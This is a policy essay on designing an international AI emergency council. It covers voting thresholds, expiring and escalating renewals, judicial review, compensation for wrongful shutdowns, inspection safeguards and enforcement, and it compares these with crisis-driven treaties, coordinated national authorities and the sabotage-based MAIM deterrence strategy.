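A government might accept an order because it signed the treaty, because the council followed a fair procedure, or because the order did more good than harm. Philosophers disagree about how much each of these adds to an institution's legitimacy, meaning its right to make such decisions. *The politics of legitimacy* (2010) describes the view of the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane that state consent is not enough, and that a sound standard combines procedure with results. *Democracy, Legitimacy, and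 Global Governance* (Lefkowitz 2016) gives results more independent weight. On this view, an international institution can have some legitimacy because of the good it does, even if it is undemocratic and states did not agree to it under fair conditions.

Countries often sign agreements under pressure, which weakens their consent. Under MacAskill's plan, for example, a country that refused to stop training frontier models would lose all AI-related trade. A small country might sign because it could not afford to lose that trade.

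A supermajority mainly improves the procedure. Ten votes out of fifteen show that an order has wide support and that no single government controls the council. The threshold also improves results, because fewer false alarms lead to orders. It adds nothing to consent, because an outvoted state accepted the voting rule when it joined, whether that rule requires a supermajority or a simple majority.

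A supermajority rule also does little to protect the states that lose the vote. Ten governments can follow the rule and still agree to ruin a rival state's company. States with no seat are worse off. If all 193 UN members joined the treaty, 178 would be outside a fifteen-member council, and raising the threshold from ten votes to twelve would not give any of them a vote. Protection for all these states has to come from limits on what the council may order and for how long, and from a remedy if the council is wrong.

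### Powers that outlast the crisis

International bodies have taken emergency powers that no clause clearly allowed. The political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen argues in *International authority and the emergency problematique* (2019) that the UN Security Council, the WHO and the European Union have all responded to crises by stretching their authority and infringing rights. His book *Emergency powers of international organizations*, published the same year, traces what happened to such powers afterwards in six cases. Four of these cases form two pairs with opposite outcomes, according to his summary in E-International Relations, *International Organizations' Emergency Powers*.

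| Body and crisis | Power it took | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council, after 11 September 2001 | Making general laws for all states | Kept, and used again in 2004 to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists |
| Security Council, after 11 September 2001 | Sanctions on named terrorism suspects, without access to a court | Partly rolled back |
| WHO, SARS outbreak of 2003 | New authority to manage an outbreak | Largely kept, in revised health regulations |
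| WHO, swine flu pandemic of 2009 | Emergency measures after declaring a pandemic | Partly rolled back, after a backlash |

The remaining cases come from the European Union. During the euro crisis, for example, the European Central Bank became a lender of last resort to governments and set conditions on their budgets in return.

Kreuder-Sonnen explains the outcomes by proportionality. After a crisis, supporters of a power argue that it is necessary and works, while opponents argue that it does too much harm. The side with the more believable case tends to win. In 2004 many governments still feared terrorism intensely, and the Security Council's new laws limited only the freedom of states. The sanctions lists denied individuals a hearing, and public fear had faded by the time the dispute over them peaked, between 2006 and 2012. The balance of power among states does not explain the difference,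 because the United States and most other permanent members wanted to keep both powers.

This is plausible, but the two Security Council cases can't show which factor mattered more, because fear was high in the case where the intrusion was mild and low in the case where it was severe. It is also easier to recognise an argument as believable after it has succeeded.

Opponents of the sanctions lists needed a court's help to win better protections. In 2008 the EU's highest court struck down the EU measures that applied the sanctions to Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, almost seven years after the Security Council had listed him. The council then made concessions, starting in 2009 with an ombudsperson to examine removal requests from people on the al-Qaeda list. Since 2011, when the ombudsperson recommends removing a name, it comes off after 60 days unless every member of the sanctions committee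 wants to keep it or one of them refers the case to the full council. This reversed vote protects the accused, and an AI treaty could use one to end orders that an independent reviewer considers unjustified.

If Kreuder-Sonnen is right, the mildest powers in an AI treaty are the most likely to become permanent. Customers harmed by a shutdown will complain until it ends, but a continuing demand for companies' logs harms nobody visibly, and AI will probably still look dangerous a year later. A quick procedure is appropriate for such demands, but they need an expiry date at least as much as shutdowns do. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen also argue in *Securitization and emergency governance in global health* that emergency powers at an international body make it easier to treat further problems as emergencies.

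The danger would remain even if the treaty left out emergency powers. Kreuder-Sonnen points out that international organisations have no proper emergency constitutions, so their exceptional measures tend to be informal, secretive and outside the law. Vabulas (2020), in a review of Kreuder-Sonnen's book, describes the Security Council's lawmaking after 2001 as rule by decree. A council without an emergency clause might improvise in the same way if it faced an AI attack.

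### Renewals that need more votes each time

In 2004, Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed an "emergency constitution" that national legislatures could use to stop emergency powers from becoming permanent. He was responding to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and he expected frightened politicians to restrict civil liberties after each new attack and never restore them.

Under the version Ackerman published in The American Prospect, a president could act alone for a week or two while Congress considered the matter. The powers would then lapse unless a majority of both houses voted to continue them for two months. The next two months would require 60% of the votes, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%. Ackerman wrote that he was not committed to these particular details. South Africa's constitution already has a similar rule with fewer steps. A simple majority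 of the National Assembly can approve an emergency at first, but later extensions require 60%.

The table applies Ackerman's percentages to a council of fifteen, with the same assumed voters as before. In the last column, six states always vote to continue the order, perhaps because it hurts a competitor.

| Vote | Votes needed | Refusals that end the order | Passes in a real emergency | Passes in a false alarm, six always vote yes |
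|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (majority) | 8 | 8 | 0.996 | 0.80 |
| Second (60%) | 9 | 7 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| Third (70%) | 11 | 5 | 0.84 | 0.10 |
| Fourth and later (80%) | 12 | 4 | 0.65 | 0.03 |

The rising thresholds work very well against the hostile bloc. If the other nine members judge afresh each time, an unjustified order has a 0.001 probability of surviving all four votes, compared with 0.42 if every vote required only a simple majority.

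But a justified order has a 53% chance of passing all four votes (0.996 × 0.982 × 0.836 × 0.648), compared with 98% under a constant simple majority. The later votes also favour whoever wants to protect the system. By the fourth vote, countries A, B and C in the invented case need one ally to put the model back online.

Better evidence can make up for much of this. If weeks of investigation raise each member's chance of recognising a real emergency from 0.8 to 0.9, 94% of justified orders pass the twelve-vote stage. The rule requires the case for an order to become more convincing over time, which is reasonable for a shutdown that was first ordered on poor evidence.

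The schedule needs three changes for an AI council:

1. **Shorter intervals.** Two months is a long time for hospitals to go without a service. A shutdown could lapse after one week, then after two more, then monthly.
2. **A higher start.** If a shutdown takes ten votes to order, Ackerman's second stage would make it easier to continue than to begin. The sequence should be ten, eleven, twelve.
3. **No fresh starts.** Supporters could let an order lapse and declare a new emergency at the lower threshold. Ackerman's answer is to lower the threshold only gradually, at the pace it rose. An AI treaty should apply this to repeat orders against the same system, so that a new attack with a different model still gets a quick response.

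Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, objects that Ackerman's diagnosis rules out his remedy. If politicians are eager to keep emergency powers, for instance, why would they pass a law that takes them away? This is less of a problem for a treaty, since most governments would negotiate it without knowing whom an emergency order will hurt.

A more practical difficulty is that a lasting danger may need lasting measures. If thieves copy a dangerous model's weights, the copies will not disappear after six months, yet four governments could then end a restriction that still protected everyone else. An absolute end date would be worse. Poland's constitution limits a state of emergency to 90 days, plus one extension of up to 60, even if the emergency continues. Ackerman criticises this limit because it invites governments to break the law.

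The better solution is to use emergency orders while members prepare an ordinary rule, such as permanent identity checks for people who rent large numbers of chips. If a single objection could block the ordinary rule, the council would have to keep renewing the emergency order, so a treaty with rising thresholds needs an ordinary procedure without a veto.

### Sunset clauses and closed lists

A sunset clause ends a measure on a set date unless the members renew it, which is stricter than a duty to review it. A duty to review can easily become a formality. The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 told Congress to meet every six months to consider ending each emergency, and Congress ignored this duty for decades while presidents kept renewing the emergencies. It is unclear what happens if the Christoph plan's seven-day review ends in deadlock, so drafters should specify that the order then lapses.

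A closed list limits the council to the powers the treaty names. *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (Tribe and Gudridge, 2004) criticises Ackerman's scheme because it seems to leave the content of the emergency powers to improvisation. Christoph names four powers but introduces them with "include", so the list is open. One item, "emergency patches or controls", could cover almost anything.

A closed list may not include the order needed to respond to a new kind of incident. A treaty could allow an unlisted measure if twelve members agree and it lasts no more than 48 hours. The treaty should forbid some actions altogether, such as changing the council's membership or voting rules during an emergency.

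Even a listed power can be excessive in a particular case, so each order should also pass a proportionality test. The council would have to find that the order is likely to reduce the harm, that no milder order would do nearly as well, and that the harm it prevents is greater than the harm it causes. An order to close all of a company's services because of one model would fail the second part. The council should record which milder order it rejected and why, so that judges have something specific to check.

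### Judges and published reasons

The Christoph plan requires urgent hearings to be held within 48 hours of a complaint. If the company in the act-first timetable complained as soon as it received the order, at hour 11, it would get a hearing by hour 59. The full council's deadline is hour 58, so the judges could usually examine the council's decision instead of a hurried one by three officials.

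The passage on urgent disputes does not specify who holds the hearing. The highest court in Christoph's plan is a tribunal of nine judges on six-year terms, whose decisions need a two-thirds majority, or six votes. If five judges found an order unlawful, they would be one vote short of cancelling it. Because the council also needs a two-thirds vote to issue an order, orders would be hard to start and bad ones hard to overturn. A simple majority of the judges should be enough to suspend an order. Three judges could hold the first hearing if the full tribunal can't meet in time.

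Judges often defer to governments during a crisis. In 1944, for example, the US Supreme Court upheld the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Judges on an AI tribunal would struggle to decide in two days whether a model was behind an attack. They could still check whether the power was on the list, whether the council made the required findings, and whether any member should have stayed out of the vote. Later, with more time and evidence, they would issue rulings that set limits for the next emergency.

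These limits don't work if the evidence is secret. Christoph would record disputes in a public database, with sensitive technical information removed. The council should record its orders the same way and publish a short statement of reasons, with each member's vote, within a day. It could withhold details that would help attackers until engineers had fixed the security flaws.

Outvoted members and the judges should get the full evidence immediately. Ackerman proposes a similar safeguard for legislatures. Opposition parties would hold most seats on the committees that oversee an emergency, and afterwards the opposition parties would lead an inquiry and publish a report within a year. On an AI council, the states that voted against an order could choose the head of the inquiry from a list approved by the majority.

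The World Internet Conference report recommends hearings on major decisions in global AI governance, partly to check that the procedure is fair and representative. There would be no time for a full hearing before an emergency order, but the order's first renewal would be a good occasion for one.

### Paying for wrongful shutdowns

Compensation shifts some of the cost of a false alarm from the people harmed to the governments responsible. Canada's Emergencies Act provides for compensation to people harmed by emergency measures. Without a rule set in advance, payment may come very late. Congress did not grant $20,000 to each surviving Japanese American interned in the Second World War until 1988.

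Who pays for a mistaken shutdown affects how members vote. Suppose one costs a company and its customers $150 million. If all fifteen members share the bill equally, each pays $10 million however it voted. If only the ten that supported the order pay, each owes $15 million, and a government can avoid the risk by voting no. Charging only the supporters would make missed emergencies more likely, so every member should contribute to a common fund under a fixed formula.

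Drafters also need to decide what "wrongful" means. An order can be lawful and reasonable on the evidence but still turn out to be a mistake. Hospitals and other users should receive compensation in that case too, because they did nothing to cause the alarm. The company has a weaker claim, especially if it withheld logs that would have cleared its model. Compensating every company in full would also reduce companies' incentive to keep their systems under control. But if judges find that the council broke the treaty, the company should recover all its losses.

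### Keeping inspections from becoming espionage

An emergency inspection could reveal a company's model weights, training methods or military customers. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Intelligence agencies would try to use an AI inspectorate in similar ways, and a government that expected this would have good reason to keep inspectors out.

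The risk is also commercial. Christoph wants researchers from companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind on the Scientific Advisory Board. They have relevant expertise, but in the hypothetical case they might be examining a competitor's model. The treaty should exclude competitors' employees from such investigations and bar inspectors from working for a competitor for perhaps two years afterwards.

It should also forbid using the information for anything except responding to the incident or prosecuting those responsible. Inspectors could examine model weights on the company's machines but not copy them. A state that used an inspection to spy could lose its right to nominate inspectors, and the organisation could pay damages for leaks. These rules would make spying harder and give victims who discovered it a remedy, but they would not stop a determined intelligence service.

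### States without a seat

Most states have had little part in international AI governance. The World Internet Conference report cites a UN advisory body's count of participation in seven major AI initiatives. Only 7 of the 193 UN member states took part in all seven, 68 in some, and 118 in none. A separate survey of 40 countries found that only six had signed all five of the main international declarations on AI safety.

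These figures show which countries took part, but not whether the others wanted to. Some of the initiatives belong to groups such as the G7, which most countries cannot join, while other countries may have had more urgent priorities. The report uses the figures to support a system centred on the UN, but the problem they describe exists under any system.

Forethought's plan for a US-led project takes the opposite approach. Its founding members would be the United States, four close intelligence allies, and four countries essential to making AI chips. Forethought concedes that this is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control. The plan reserves 10% of the project's equity for countries in good standing, half divided equally among them and half by population. If every UN member qualified,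 a country of ten million people would get about 0.03% of the project's equity. A seat on the board requires more than 1% of the investment.

States with the most computing power have a claim to extra voting weight because they would have to carry out a shutdown, but if votes depended only on computing power, some regions would have almost no votes. According to the World Internet Conference, Africa has less than 1% of the world's most powerful supercomputers. African hospitals could still be attacked or lose a service in a shutdown, so states with no computing power to bargain with can be harmed if a vote blocks a necessary shutdown or approves an unnecessary one.

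A reasonable compromise is to require some support from computing states for a shutdown, as the eight-vote rule does by requiring votes from at least two of the five, and to give every other state rights that don't depend on having a vote. Any treaty member could call a meeting, address the council if an incident or order affected that member, request an exemption for its hospitals, and claim compensation. Elected seats should rotate among regions.

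Even these rights would not make states equal in an emergency. Völkerrechtsblog's *The limits of emergency mechanisms* (2014) uses the Ebola outbreak in West Africa to argue that thinking about a crisis only as an emergency can be misleading, because emergency procedures leave deeper questions of distribution unresolved. After an AI incident, a country with few security engineers would still take longer to recover, however fairly the council voted.

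### A checklist for a draft clause

A good clause should allow a "yes" to each of these questions. It helps to test the answers on the invented attack and on a false alarm that six of country A's rivals support.

1. Does every order, including a demand for information, expire on a set date even if the council fails to meet or agree?
2. Does each renewal need at least as many votes as the original order, with no way to reset the count by declaring a new emergency?
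3. Can members replace a long-running order with an ordinary rule without needing consensus?
4. Does the text limit the council to named powers, and forbid it to change its own membership or voting rules?
5. Must the council explain why a milder order would not have been enough?
6. Do members with a company involved have to stay out of the vote?
7. Can a majority of independent judges suspend an order within days?
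8. Do outvoted states see all the evidence, and does the public get reasons and a record of the votes?
9. Is there already a fund to compensate users after a false alarm, whichever way their government voted?
10. Are there penalties for using an inspection to gain commercial or military secrets?
11. Can a state without a seat call a meeting, speak at it and ask for exemptions?

Lacking an end date is the most serious flaw in an emergency order, because the order can then outlast the emergency even if every other safeguard works.

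## Getting states and companies to comply, and the alternatives

An order can pass every test on that list and still have no effect. Suppose ten members vote to shut down the model in the invented case, and country A, which voted against, tells the company to keep it running. The council has no police and does not control the servers, so it needs national law to make the company comply and the other members to put pressure on A.

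### From a vote to a company

A treaty does not automatically bind companies, or even a country's own courts. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to review the cases of about fifty Mexican citizens on death row. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that the judgment was not enforceable in American courts because Congress had not passed a law to make it so. Texas executed one of the men that August.

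Sanctions law is a better model. The UN Participation Act of 1945 lets the American president carry out Security Council sanctions by executive order, and Britain's United Nations Act of 1946 gives its government a similar power. An AI version of these laws should also protect companies that comply from lawsuits by customers who lose their service, since companies that fear being sued will delay.

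Christoph leaves this step to the members, who would pass their own legislation and enforce the rules on their own territory. This gives a willing government the authority it lacks, but doesn't help when a government has the authority and declines to use it.

The company might comply anyway. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover if it fails to do so. If B were an EU country, the company might close the service everywhere to protect its European business. But A could forbid the company from complying, just as EU law bars European companies from complying with certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran.

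### The pressure a council could apply

Besides cutting off compute, Christoph's plan restricts trade in AI hardware with "non-compliant entities". It adds compulsory outside audits, public disclosure, and fines that depend on an organisation's size and the severity of the violation. An independent panel would hear appeals within thirty days. Organisations that report their own violations would pay lower fines, and early adopters would get priority in research collaborations.

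Most of these penalties seem designed for companies and laboratories. They would work well against a developer that is based in a small country and rents its chips abroad. They would be much weaker against the United States or China if either refused to comply, because the data centres are on that state's territory and its officials would have to collect the fines.

Trade limits have worked in other treaties. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. Other governments have some leverage over American AI, since its chips come from factories in Taiwan that use Dutch machines. But Taiwan depends on the United States for its security and is not a UN member, so it seems very unlikely to enforce a UN body's embargo on American companies. An embargo would also not affect the chips the company already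 has.

Christoph also proposes giving major powers benefits that they could lose. They would chair important committees, get preferred access to shared research infrastructure, and have the right to sell safety-certified systems. The United States and China might also jointly lead the verification work. Losing these benefits would badly hurt a country without its own AI industry, but the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, could do without them.

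Penalties work too slowly to end an attack that spreads in hours, so the threat of a penalty has to influence A's decision beforehand. A's estimate of how likely the penalty is therefore matters as much as its size. Suppose obeying an order would cost A $2 billion and the penalty for refusing would cost $5 billion. If A thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the other members will impose the penalty, refusing costs $1 billion on average, and A refuses. If A thinks the chance is one in two, refusing costs $2.5 billion on average, and A obeys.

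The best way to raise that chance is to make penalties automatic through a reversed vote, as the World Trade Organization does. When a state loses a case and doesn't comply, the winner can get permission to retaliate unless every member, including the winner, votes to refuse it. Brazil won permission to retaliate against the United States over cotton subsidies, and in 2010 the United States agreed to pay about $147 million a year to support Brazilian cotton farmers. So a body with no force of its own can make a superpower pay, but Brazil had started the case in 2002, and the United States paid so that it could keep the subsidies for the time being.

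### Whether the threshold matters if a major power can refuse

A sceptic could say that it doesn't matter whether an order needs eight or ten votes, because the United States or China will ignore any result it dislikes. We can test this with the earlier model. Suppose the attack stops only if A, B and C all carry out the order, and each of the fifteen members votes yes with probability 0.8 in a real emergency. The table shows the chance that a justified order passes and all three host countries comply.

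| Votes needed | Hosts obey only orders they voted for | Hosts also obey half of the orders they opposed | Hosts obey every order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.996 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| 12 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| 15 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The sceptic is mostly right about the choice between eight votes and ten. It changes the success rate by at most six percentage points, while whether hosts obey orders they opposed changes the rate by more than forty. If hosts never obey such orders, the council adds nothing, because three governments that shared their evidence and acted whenever all three agreed would succeed just as often (0.8^3, or 0.51).

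The voting threshold still matters. Under unanimity, any of the twelve countries that don't host the model could also block the order, so it would almost always fail. A two-thirds rule removes those twelve vetoes, even if the hosts keep theirs in practice. But if A always protects its company and ignores the council, the order fails under every voting rule.

### What a recorded vote adds

Supporters of voting can reply that a public defeat makes refusal politically harder. Under consensus, A can block a proposal by objecting quietly, but after a recorded vote of ten to five, its government has to explain to its allies why it is defying them while their hospitals are offline.

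A UN vote in February 2026 is a partial test. The General Assembly was choosing the forty members of a new scientific panel on AI. The United States asked for a recorded vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Its representative cited sovereignty and called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The United States lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China.

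The American government apparently saw the recorded vote as a chance to publicise its objection, while the majority regretted having one. The representatives of Uruguay and Mexico both said so. This counts against the idea that isolation deters a major power. But it is weak evidence about emergencies, because refusing to stop an attack on foreign hospitals would be far harder to defend than voting against a panel of scientists, which hurts nobody.

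The panel went ahead because it needed no help from the United States. Similarly, the other members could take some emergency measures without A's cooperation. They could share the attackers' methods, block the company's servers from their own networks, and shut down the copies in B and C. A recorded vote could give them legal cover for these measures and trigger the automatic penalties described above. A would probably worry more about these consequences than about the embarrassment.

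A major power won't always be isolated, either. In November 2026 a UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with more than 40 abstentions, after both the United States and the European Union objected (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026)). That is 58% of the votes for and against, so the draft would have failed under a two-thirds rule. Interest in AI is growing, but the November vote suggests that agreement has not grown with it. The Assembly's president counted 128 delegations that raised AI in the September debate, up from five in the debate four years earlier (Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026)).

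### Preparing now and agreeing after a crisis

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, that governments may not accept binding rules until something goes badly wrong. They think the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry by treaty, and that China cannot accept inspectors with access to confidential model weights. A crisis could make cooperation preferable to inaction, but only for a short time. Governments should therefore prepare treaty texts, national crisis powers and private channels between officials in advance.

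One of their examples is an amendment to the Montreal Protocol that phases down a group of refrigerant gases. A full American-led draft existed years before governments were ready to agree, and this draft sped up the final deal in 2016. For AI, they suggest a text made of separate modules, so negotiators could choose the parts that fit the crisis.

They compare three past crises:

- **The financial crisis of 2007–08** hit all the major economies at once. Central banks and finance ministries already existed and could act, and lasting reforms followed, including the Financial Stability Board and new capital rules for banks.
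- **WannaCry**, a ransomware attack in May 2017, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reformed its own crisis response, but little changed internationally, because no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared mechanism.
- **COVID-19** was the most serious of the three, yet it produced little lasting machinery for similar threats. Governments argued about its origin and blamed one another.

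Three chosen cases can't show how often a crisis leads to agreement, but they suggest which features help. The invented case has some of them, since the harm is obvious and computer security has respected experts. But the harm is very uneven. A's company is involved and other countries' hospitals are offline, so governments might argue about blame as they did over COVID-19.

Five months after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, governments adopted a convention that obliges states to warn one another about nuclear accidents, but they did not give any international body the power to close a reactor. The Financial Stability Board, set up after the 2008 financial crisis, makes decisions that do not legally bind its members. A crisis may therefore lead governments to accept reporting duties and common standards but keep the power to order shutdowns for themselves.

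The best argument for this approach is that it requires little and can begin immediately. Rivals will accept some of it even without a disaster, as the incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 shows. Its great weakness is that it offers no binding response to the first catastrophe, which could be the worst. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves call it second-best. They also warn that countries left out of the negotiations after 2008 had rules imposed on them, and a treaty signed in a hurry could repeat that.

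### Coordination without a new authority

National authorities could also follow a shared plan without answering to a higher authority. In September 2024, scientists from China, the United States and other countries met in Venice for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings on AI risks. They called on states to create authorities that can detect and respond to AI incidents at home, and on those authorities to develop a global contingency plan together. They also wanted an international body to bring the authorities together, though its main task would be to make sure states prepared properly.

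Wilkinson and colleagues make a more operational proposal, in which the international network of AI safety and security institutes could host rapid-response teams. These teams would diagnose an incident, advise governments and help contain the damage. Several governments have such institutes, which already test models together and have agreements with leading developers. Each government would also have domestic crisis powers that take effect under set conditions. It could demand data quickly, temporarily restrict a system and alert its partners, subject to the courts and transparency rules.

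This could be very fast. An independent researcher stopped WannaCry's spread on the first day by buying a domain name that the malware was checking, and no government had to authorise it. In the invented case, the technical teams in A, B and C could compare logs within an hour or two, and each government could give the same order under its own law.

The plan fails if one host refuses, but a council also fails if the hosts ignore its orders. Shared technical work might help more than a vote. If it raised each host's chance of recognising a real emergency from 0.8 to 0.9, all three would act in 73% of real emergencies (0.9^3), slightly more than the 70% for a ten-vote council whose hosts obey half the orders they oppose. A council with the same improved evidence would do better still, so this is a reason to build the technical teams first, not to give up on the council.

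Membership is a bigger problem. Wilkinson and colleagues would start with allies that already share intelligence, and the institutes' network had no Chinese member when it began work in November 2024. An allied team could not inspect a Chinese data centre or easily persuade Beijing that its evidence was genuine. Countries under attack that host no AI systems would also have no formal way to make the countries that do listen to them. A treaty could at least let them call a meeting.

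### Deterrence by sabotage

Both of those approaches ultimately need the refusing state's consent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe one that doesn't. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.) They expect a state to treat a rival's attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to its survival, because a rival that loses control of the system endangers everyone, and one that keeps control may dominate everyone else. They therefore expect other states to threaten to disable the project, which should discourage anyone from starting one.

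They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would move up a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

1. Spying on the developer's staff and facilities.
2. Covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
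5. Threats against things unrelated to AI.

They argue that sabotage is easier than defence. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and spies could still get in. They are doubtful about treaties because military planners want the very capabilities a treaty would ban: "Without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged." The threat could also support an agreement by giving states leverage to demand inspections. They also mention jointly controlled off-switches.

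Critics, including researchers at RAND, doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, whereas a MAIM attack has to come before the harm, based on intelligence about what is happening inside a rival's computers. If the line between acceptable and unacceptable projects is unclear, a developer may cross it without knowing, or a nervous government may think it has. Sabotage may also only delay a project. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and continued to enrich uranium.

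States able to attack alone would act on false alarms much more often than a council that has to vote. Suppose there were five such states, and each had a 0.3 probability of attacking in a false alarm, the figure used for council members. At least one would attack in 83% of false alarms (1 − 0.7^5), compared with 0.4% for a ten-vote council. Governments would presumably want much better evidence before attacking than before voting, but even if each attacked in only 5% of false alarms, the chance that at least one would attack would be 23%.

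Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain their escalation ladders to one another in advance, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. These measures would reduce the danger, but several need the sort of agreement that MAIM was supposed to make unnecessary.

MAIM also suits a different kind of emergency, in which the target is a large project, housed in a few known buildings, to train a more powerful system. In the invented case, the model is already serving customers in three countries. A cyberattack on A's data centre might cut off more hospitals, would not disable a stolen copy, and could look to A like part of the original attack. The smaller countries whose hospitals are offline probably couldn't carry out such an attack.

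### Deterrence combined with an international body

The 2026 IOCCR plan tries to combine MAIM with a standing organisation. Besides the organisation's own penalties and the members' collective off-switch, states with the means could attack a data centre as a last resort. A country that kept chips on its territory could ignore the penalties, but it would still face the off-switch and the threat of attack. The members could also use both against the organisation if somebody captured it.

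Of the proposals discussed here, only this one has a serious answer to a major power that refuses. It also removes much of the guesswork from MAIM, because inspectors would be inside the facilities. The drawback is how it would be brought about. Countries such as France and Britain would announce in advance, in deliberately vague terms, which AI projects they would act against. They would begin with trade restrictions and sabotage, and could end with missile strikes on data centres. The author is unsure whether this would do more good than harm. Such threats against an ally or a nuclear power could easily start the conflict they are meant to prevent, and would make it politically harder for the threatened government to join.

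| Approach | Speed | Risk of escalation | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing body with a vote | Hours to days, after years of building | Low to moderate, if penalties lead to retaliation | Poor among major powers |
| Treaty text ready for use after a crisis | Too late for the first crisis | Low | Better, while the memory is fresh |
| Coordinated national authorities | Hours, if every host agrees | Low | Good, though easiest among allies |
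| Deterrence by sabotage | Hours for a prepared cyberattack | High | Needs no consent, but the target will resent it |
| IOCCR with independent deterrence | Fast once built | High while states are being pressed to join | Very poor at present |

### What would persuade states to agree in advance

States sometimes give powers away before they know who will suffer from them. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention accepted inspections they cannot refuse. The six founders of the European Coal and Steel Community went from a public proposal in May 1950 to a working authority over their coal and steel in August 1952. But the six were neighbours that had just fought a war, and none was a superpower protecting its most valuable industry.

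Current politics are less favourable. The United States objects even to a UN panel that only writes reports. China supports a role for the UN but is also building its own institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which launched in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries (Mills 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). If the United States led a rival group, each body could vote quickly but could not give orders in the other's data centres.

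Christoph proposes to win over reluctant states by letting them observe first and join later, or accept some duties without ratifying the whole treaty. This is sensible if the early duties are mild. A government that has handed over logs in two or three incidents, and seen the council keep them confidential, has some evidence about how the council would use a stronger power. Partial membership would be harmful if a state could take the benefits and permanently opt out of shutdown orders.

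Companies must also benefit from the treaty, because they will lobby their governments about joining. American chemical manufacturers supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because it restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members. AI developers might support a treaty for a similar reason if members bought advanced AI services only from companies in member countries. They might also prefer one predictable emergency procedure to having fifteen governments each block their models separately.

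The last obstacle is that neither the United States nor China will want to accept shutdown orders before the other does. A treaty can solve this by taking effect only when both have joined, but either could then delay the whole treaty by staying out. The treaty banning all nuclear tests, which opened for signature in 1996, needs ratification by 44 named states and is still not in force. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed ratification by any 65 states and took effect about four years after it opened for signature. An AI treaty could use both methods. The duties to warn other members, preserve logs and admit inspectors would begin once a modest number of states had ratified, and the power to order shutdowns only when the United States, China and the other main host countries were all members.
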